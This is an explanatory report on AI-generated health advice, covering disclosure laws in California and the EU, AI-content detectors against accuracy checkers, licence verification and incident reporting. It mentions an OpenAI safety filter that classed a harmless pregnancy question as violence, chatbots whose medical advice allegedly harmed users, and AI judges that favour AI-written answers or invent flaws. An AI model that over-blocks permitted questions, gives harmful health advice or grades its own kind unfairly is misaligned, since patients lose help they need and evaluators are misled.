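YouTube treats health as a sensitive subject and puts a more prominent AI label on the video itself, not just in the description. But it doesn't ask creators to disclose that AI wrote their script. A real person could read out a model's advice on cancer without any label, even though the advice itself could hurt someone. The platforms ban some harmful health misinformation whether or not AI produced it, so labeling a video that promotes a false cure doesn't make it acceptable.

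These rules work unevenly. Facebook videos of "Dr Camille Reyes" were unlabelled, and Google Korea added labels only after a complaint.

Medical journals also rely on authors to disclose their use of AI. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which since 2023 has asked for this disclosure in the cover letter and in the paper. Authors should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or figures in the methods section. A chatbot can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The committee sets no fixed penalty for failing to disclose, but an editor can reject or retract the paper. Doctors who read only the title and abstract won't see the disclosure.

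### A doctor skims a draft and sends it

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. A model drafts a reply advising her to keep taking them and stand up slowly. Her doctor glances at the draft for a few seconds and sends it.

In California, a clinic must tell a patient that AI drafted a message unless a doctor "read and reviewed" the draft. The law has no test for what counts as review, so a doctor could say that a glance was enough, and the patient will probably see no notice. The doctor would have trouble defending that claim before the medical board if a log showed that the message was open for only three seconds.

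In the EU, the rule on published text doesn't apply to the doctor's reply, because it is private correspondence. The rule on chatbots applies only when a person deals directly with an AI system. The European Commission says that someone who uses AI to help write to customers is not exposing them to direct interaction. It adds that companies must not avoid the duty merely because a human could review the output. The output is exempt only if people have "properly reviewed" and sent it, so a quick skim by the doctor might not be enough. Even then, the software's provider, not the doctor, would be responsible for designing it to inform patients. The patient would most likely not be told that AI was used, unless national medical law requires it.

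Small changes to the story alter the answer considerably:

| What the clinic does | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor checks the draft carefully and sends it | No notice | No notice |
| The doctor skims the draft and sends it | Probably no notice, but open to challenge | Probably no notice, but open to challenge |
| The software sends the reply with no human review | Notice and instructions for reaching a human | The patient must know that it comes from AI |
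| The clinic skims a general version and publishes it on its website | AB 3030 doesn't apply | Label required |

The last row is the oddest. In the EU, an AI-generated article for the public needs a label if a person has only skimmed it. A skimmed reply to a patient about her own tablets probably doesn't, even though she is more likely to act on it.

AB 1979, a bill before the California legislature in August 2026, would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can use their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It would not require any new notice to patients. The Medical Board of California took a neutral position on the bill, while Epic, whose software drafts many such replies, was among its opponents.

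### Who would find out?

Detectors can help enforce some of these rules much more than others, because whether someone has broken a rule often depends on facts that can't be inferred from the text.

| Rule | What an investigator must establish | How much a detector or watermark helps |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | AI wrote the message and no clinician reviewed it | Little, because neither shows whether anyone read the draft |
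| AB 489 | An AI system claims or implies a licence | Somewhat for videos, but a licence search may be enough |
| EU label for deepfakes | AI made the video and its maker acted professionally | A lot, especially if the video has a watermark |
| EU label for text | AI wrote the article and nobody checked its substance | Enough to justify asking the publisher for evidence of a review |
| China's platform labels | The content shows signs of AI | The rule depends on it |
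| Journal policies | The author used AI and did not disclose it | Enough to justify asking the author |

For AI-drafted replies, requiring clinics to keep records would be more useful than any detector. A regulator could then ask how many replies were sent unchanged within seconds. None of the rules described here requires clinics to record or report that number.

There has been little time for enforcement. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for four months, and the marking duty for older systems for only three days. AB 3030 is nearly two years old, but the Medical Board's August paper describes the law without reporting any case brought under it. A lack of cases could mean that clinics comply, or that patients cannot tell when they don't.

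Most enforcement so far has relied on rules other than disclosure requirements. Google Korea removed 10 channels under YouTube's own guidelines, and the Delhi High Court's order protected Devi Shetty's likeness. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely its AI made serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing. The state relied on its ordinary law against deceptive trade practices and did not have to prove who or what had written a particular text.

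## Is it better to check who wrote an answer or whether it is right?

Whether an answer is right matters more to a patient than who wrote it. For ordinary medical advice, a good accuracy checker would be more useful than even a perfect AI detector, but current checkers make many mistakes, especially on long answers. Where most AI content is bad, as with fake doctors who sell supplements, knowing that AI made something is about as informative as checking its accuracy. Other safeguards hold an identifiable person or company responsible for the advice, which requires neither kind of software.

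### The case for checking origin

Readers judge advice partly by who gives it and why, and they can't do that if the source is hidden. DeVerna and colleagues compare AI-generated health content with drug advertising. Manufacturers can advertise prescription drugs to US consumers only if they identify the message as promotional and state risks as well as benefits. Even when every claim in an advertisement is true, people who know it is an advertisement can allow for the seller's motives. For similar reasons, the researchers want platforms to detect, watermark and label synthetic health content.

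Knowing who wrote something can also expose fake agreement. DeVerna and colleagues warn that coordinated groups of AI agents can look like many independent people who believe the same health claim. Fifty mothers who say a remedy helped their babies might reasonably sway a reader, but one program writing under 50 names should not. A fact-checker can't easily test 50 personal stories, but proof that a program wrote them all would be enough to dismiss them.

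Besides labelling synthetic health content, platforms would hold it back from wide distribution under the proposal until experts had checked that it was accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own warning that public health agencies can't check the millions of personalised messages AI could produce. It might work if platforms sent experts only the posts that were about to reach a large audience. Even then, a false cancer cure posted by a human influencer would not be held for review.

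### The case for checking accuracy

False advice does the same harm whoever wrote it. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* calls identifying AI content and verifying health claims "two distinct problems", and a tool can identify AI content without checking whether its claims are true.

In January 2025, Balloli, Chi and colleagues ran 56 TikTok searches about pregnancy and the weeks after birth for *RELIANCE* (2026), and collected the top six videos for each. Clinicians judged 409 health statements from the videos. About 30% were inaccurate, and roughly half of those were harmful. The number of views, likes or followers did not help predict accuracy. The study did not sort the videos by origin, but a detector of AI-generated content would have passed every false statement that came from a person.

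Checking accuracy also lets a platform respond in proportion to the danger. Balloli and colleagues describe a video that tells pregnant women to eat vegetables to make the baby smarter, which is inaccurate but harmless. Another video promotes a "fertility cocktail", which the clinicians considered harmful. An "AI-generated" label would not distinguish between the two. It would also tend to make people trust sound AI advice a little less.

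### The case for making someone answerable

Patients have never been able to check most of what doctors tell them. They rely on the doctor's licence, and on the law if something goes wrong. The same approach to online advice would mean verifying that online doctors are real, naming a clinician responsible for each AI-drafted reply, letting patients retrieve their chatbot conversations, and reporting harm from AI advice the way doctors report drug reactions. DeVerna and colleagues support the last two measures and want US legislators to extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

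This approach works even when nobody can tell who wrote an answer or whether it is true. It also gives companies a financial reason to reduce errors. But liability and reporting mostly take effect after someone has been hurt, and a clinician who signs a draft may still have missed its mistakes.

Liability for a chatbot's advice is unsettled. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but courts have yet to decide whether it covers text that a chatbot writes. DeVerna and colleagues want legislators to remove that protection for harmful AI health content. They cite a preliminary ruling from May 2026, in which a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held Google responsible for them even though it advised users to verify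 them. The case was about reputations, but the same reasoning may apply to a chatbot's medical answers, which also rewrite sources into new statements.

Patients are already testing this question in US courts. The July lawsuit over a man's near-fatal health crisis accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). A second lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). Neither report describes a ruling.

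### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose a website holds 1,000 medical answers, half by doctors and half by a model, and that 10% of the doctors' answers and 20% of the model's are wrong. These rates are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A reader who picks an answer at random has a 15% chance of getting a wrong one.

A perfect origin detector flags all 500 of the model's answers and no others. An accuracy checker catches 80% of the wrong answers, whoever wrote them, and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones.

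| | Perfect origin detector | Imperfect accuracy checker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 500 | 205 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 150) | 100 | 120 |
| Right answers flagged (of 850) | 400 | 85 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 20% | 59% |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 10% | 4% |

The origin detector makes no mistakes about who wrote an answer, yet its flag raises the estimated chance that the answer is wrong only from 15% to 20%. The accuracy checker's flag raises it to 59%. Even a much worse checker, one that caught half of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged 35% of the right ones, would match the origin detector's 20%, though it would catch fewer errors overall.

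The result depends on the difference between the model's and the doctors' error rates. If the rates were equal, knowing which of them wrote an answer would not help predict whether it is right.

### When origin tells readers as much

Now suppose the website holds 1,000 health videos instead. Half show synthetic doctors, and 90% of those are misleading. The other half show real people, and 10% of those are misleading. A random video has a 50% chance of being misleading. That chance is 90% if the origin detector flags the video and 89% if the same accuracy checker flags it. The origin detector also catches more of the misleading videos, 450 compared with 400.

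These rates are also hypothetical, but AI-generated doctors do promote dubious products. Science Feedback reports that Polish fact-checkers found AI-generated doctors promoting shilajit, a supplement with no credible evidence of clinical benefit. Science Feedback also found French-language YouTube channels that impersonated medical professionals, some using real doctors' names.

These accounts are also deceptive in a way that checking their medical claims could miss. A synthetic doctor could post accurate tips about sleep for a month, win viewers' trust and then recommend a supplement. An accuracy checker would pass every video except perhaps the last, even though the claim to be a doctor was false from the start.

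### How well software checks medical claims

An accuracy checker usually splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to decide whether the claim is true, and it can make mistakes at each step.

Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, concentrate on the first step, dividing an answer into claims. A checker can't judge "that is too high" without also seeing "Your potassium is 5.8". The researchers therefore grouped related claims from 276 answers to medical questions into 2,524 statements, of which 13.6% were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged each statement. Its F1 score for false statements was 0.43, compared with 0.32 when it judged the smallest possible claims from the same answers.

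GPT-5.4 scored 0.43, clearly better than the 0.24 from flagging every statement. But a checker would also score 0.43 if it missed 57% of the false statements and was wrong in 57% of its flags. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.7 on two collections of much shorter texts, but half of the answers in one of them were false, so flagging everything there would have scored 0.67.

Small error rates also add up over a long answer. The answers in this study contained about nine statements each. If a checker wrongly flagged 10% of true statements, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one statement in about 61% of entirely correct answers. To reduce that figure to 10%, as in the hypothetical comparison, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of true statements.

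Some statements can't be judged without knowing who asked. Annotators reached different verdicts on 4.9% of statements depending on whether they considered them in general or for the particular patient. The totals imply that most of these were wrong in general but right for that patient, so a checker that ignored the question could flag good advice.

In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained one error, and found that models are often too critical. The best model had an F1 score of 0.71, and three medical professionals averaged 0.75. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67, no better than if it had flagged every text. When a text did contain an error, models sometimes objected to a correct sentence and missed the real mistake. Having several AI agents discuss the texts caught more errors but also produced more false alarms.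 The researchers had removed texts that all seven models used to build the test judged correctly, so everyday texts are probably easier.

Balloli and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When asked whether the TikTok videos contained inaccuracies, their best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right for 84.2% of them. Always answering "accurate" would have scored about 59%. But models did about 15% worse when they had to search a whole video for errors than when someone pointed them to a particular claim, and a viewer may not know which claim to ask about. The researchers concluded that the models weren't reliable enough to moderate content on their own.

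Safety filters can create a different problem by flagging harmless health questions. One of OpenAI's filters classed the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. A platform that used it to screen health questions could block one from a woman worried about her baby's movements.

All of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so current checkers may do better.

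### A checker needs the right evidence

*MedFabric* shows that a checker's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it finds. The researchers used GPT-4o to make 646 pairs of medical answers, one true and one false, that differed by as little as one word. For example, one answer might refer to patients with head injuries and the other to patients without them. Because AI had written both, a checker couldn't identify the false one by its style.

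Checkers without the correct source passage scored at most about 60%, on a scale where flagging everything scores 33%. With the passage, a strong model scored 91%. With a wrong passage, it scored about 35%, worse than with no evidence, because it relied on that passage. Human experts who saw a passage retrieved by search scored only 53%. Some of the difficulty came from the test itself, since a review of a sample confirmed only 86% of the supposed errors.

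The study suggests letting the checker abstain when its evidence doesn't match the question well. This raised the score from 61% to 74%, and people would judge the cases it skipped. Iqbal and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Letting GPT-5.4 search the web and medical abstracts barely helped when it had to judge nearly every statement. When it could skip statements it was unsure about, its F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.55, but it judged only 61% of all statements.

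Checking whether an answer is right works best when the evidence needed is already at hand. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a checker that compares AI-written summaries of patients' records with the records themselves. At best, it agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences. Most statements in such summaries are true, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Even so, a hospital could sensibly use a tool like this on AI drafts that refer to a patient's tests or medicines. The tool would not help with a stranger's advice on a forum, because there is no record to compare the advice with.

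A checker that relies on a model's own knowledge may rate answers too highly. *MedScore* (2025) reports that models gave medical answers higher factuality scores when judging from memory than when checking them against outside medical sources.

### Claims that nobody can settle

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Decide less, communicate more* whether experts could do the job expected of software. Five clinical experts received health claims from Reddit, each with its original post and the abstracts of ten randomised trials that a search tool had found. In the final round, all five judged the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgements they said none of the abstracts was relevant.

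One person with epilepsy believed that grapefruit might change how two seizure medicines work. No trial had tested this, and one may not be feasible. Someone else wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle", which could mean easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods. The experts interpreted claims like this differently and so reached different verdicts.

The five experts' agreement on the verdicts had a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, and for three of the five claims all the experts agreed that there was no relevant evidence. They disagreed on the other two claims, finding some relevant evidence in five of the ten judgements and none in the other five. The study also considered only randomised trials, whereas a pharmacist could use other evidence to answer a question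 about grapefruit.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that a fact-checker should hold a conversation instead of issuing a verdict. It could ask what someone means by "regulating" before looking for evidence. This approach suits a chatbot or a clinic better than a social media platform, which has to decide whether to label a post and can't question every reader.

### When doctors score worse than a model

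Accuracy scores can also be wrong about who gives better answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, gave the same medical questions to a board-certified physician and to GPT-3.5. They used software to estimate how likely each answer was to contain hallucinations, and the physician scored considerably worse than GPT-3.5.

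The software counted factual claims and gave credit for references to evidence. The physician scored 14.93 for density of factual claims and zero for references, while GPT-3.5 scored 4.97 and 1.78. The physician also mentioned more possible diagnoses, which the software counted as speculation. Doctors don't normally cite sources when they talk to patients, and this one answered "med school" when the researchers pressed for a source. Norman and colleagues present the result as a failure of the measure, because it gave lower scores for the habits of a competent doctor.

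AI models outscored physicians in a newer result that is harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that answers by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which, if anything, should have made the test harder for them.

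The models may have given better answers, but a scoring method can also favour the way they write. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used criteria from HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test, to grade Google's AI summaries. About 70% of the criteria described content an answer should include, and the rest described content it should avoid. A doctor's short answer could therefore lose many points without saying anything false. The study also found that its AI grader agreed only moderately with physicians about whether answers met such criteria.

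AI judges may also have a more direct bias, in favour of AI-written answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges of clinical answers can prefer these to human ones, partly because of length and style. It also cites a study in which AI judges preferred text with lower perplexity, which many detectors treat as a sign of AI writing. An accuracy check that used such a judge would partly measure origin, and would reward the answers that an origin detector flags. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that AI judges also sometimes misdescribe an answer or invent flaws in it.

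### Checking that a doctor is real

Checking a doctor's licence is much easier than checking everything the doctor says, and YouTube already checks licences in several countries. Health professionals can apply to have their channels recognised as health sources. They must have an active licence to practise, which the company LegitScript helps to verify. YouTube also requires the channel to focus mainly on health, have no active strikes for breaking its guidelines, and have had more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year or 1.5 million views of short videos in the past 90 days.

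YouTube gives successful applicants in the UK a badge that identifies them as genuine, licensed health workers, BBC News' *YouTube starts verifying health workers in the UK* reported in 2023. Applicants in India must also follow published guidelines on sharing health information, according to Google's *New ways for registered healthcare professionals in India to reach people*.

The badge directly addresses the problem of invented doctors, because they have no licence. It is also more informative than Meta's blue "verified" badge, which AI-generated healers have obtained on Instagram. But the scheme is voluntary, and the viewing requirement excludes doctors who are just starting out on YouTube. Because many real doctors have no badge, viewers can't treat a missing one as a sign of fraud. The badge also appears only on YouTube, so it can't protect a doctor whose face someone copies into a Facebook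 advertisement.

A licence doesn't guarantee good advice either. A licensed doctor can be wrong, sell useless supplements or read out a script written by an AI model. But a patient who has been misled knows who the doctor is and can report them to a regulator.

### Reporting harm like a drug reaction

Doctors can file a report when a drug harms someone, and enough reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have noticed. DeVerna and colleagues want a similar system for AI health advice. Patients would have a right to retrieve their own conversations and show them to a clinician, and companies would disclose the worrying exchanges they flag internally. Under such a system, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could have read what ChatGPT told him. The researchers say every major AI company already has the technical means to do this. They also want independent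 researchers to have access to the systems, because companies that report on themselves get to decide what counts as harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a broader case for government reporting of AI incidents. It cites US systems for reporting vaccine reactions, aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and cyberattacks, as well as an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

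Most of the tools for tracking harm from AI health advice are still proposals. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* offers hospitals a standard form for reporting incidents and near misses that involve a language model. The form could work for AI-drafted replies, because the hospital has both the draft and the patient's record, but it would miss most harm from chatbots that people use at home. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how little information there is about such cases. Its case study of chatbots and self-harm relies on sources such as news stories, a warning from psychologists and a statement by OpenAI about users who showed signs of suicidal thinking.

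A reporting system would face problems that drug regulators don't. Every packet of a medicine contains the same drug, but a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and on a model that its maker may since have replaced. A useful report would therefore need the full conversation, the date and the model version, which makes privacy a serious concern. People who never connect their illness with a chatbot wouldn't report it, so the reports couldn't show how often AI advice causes harm. But they could reveal repeated harms, such as a second person being poisoned with bromide after asking a chatbot how to replace salt.
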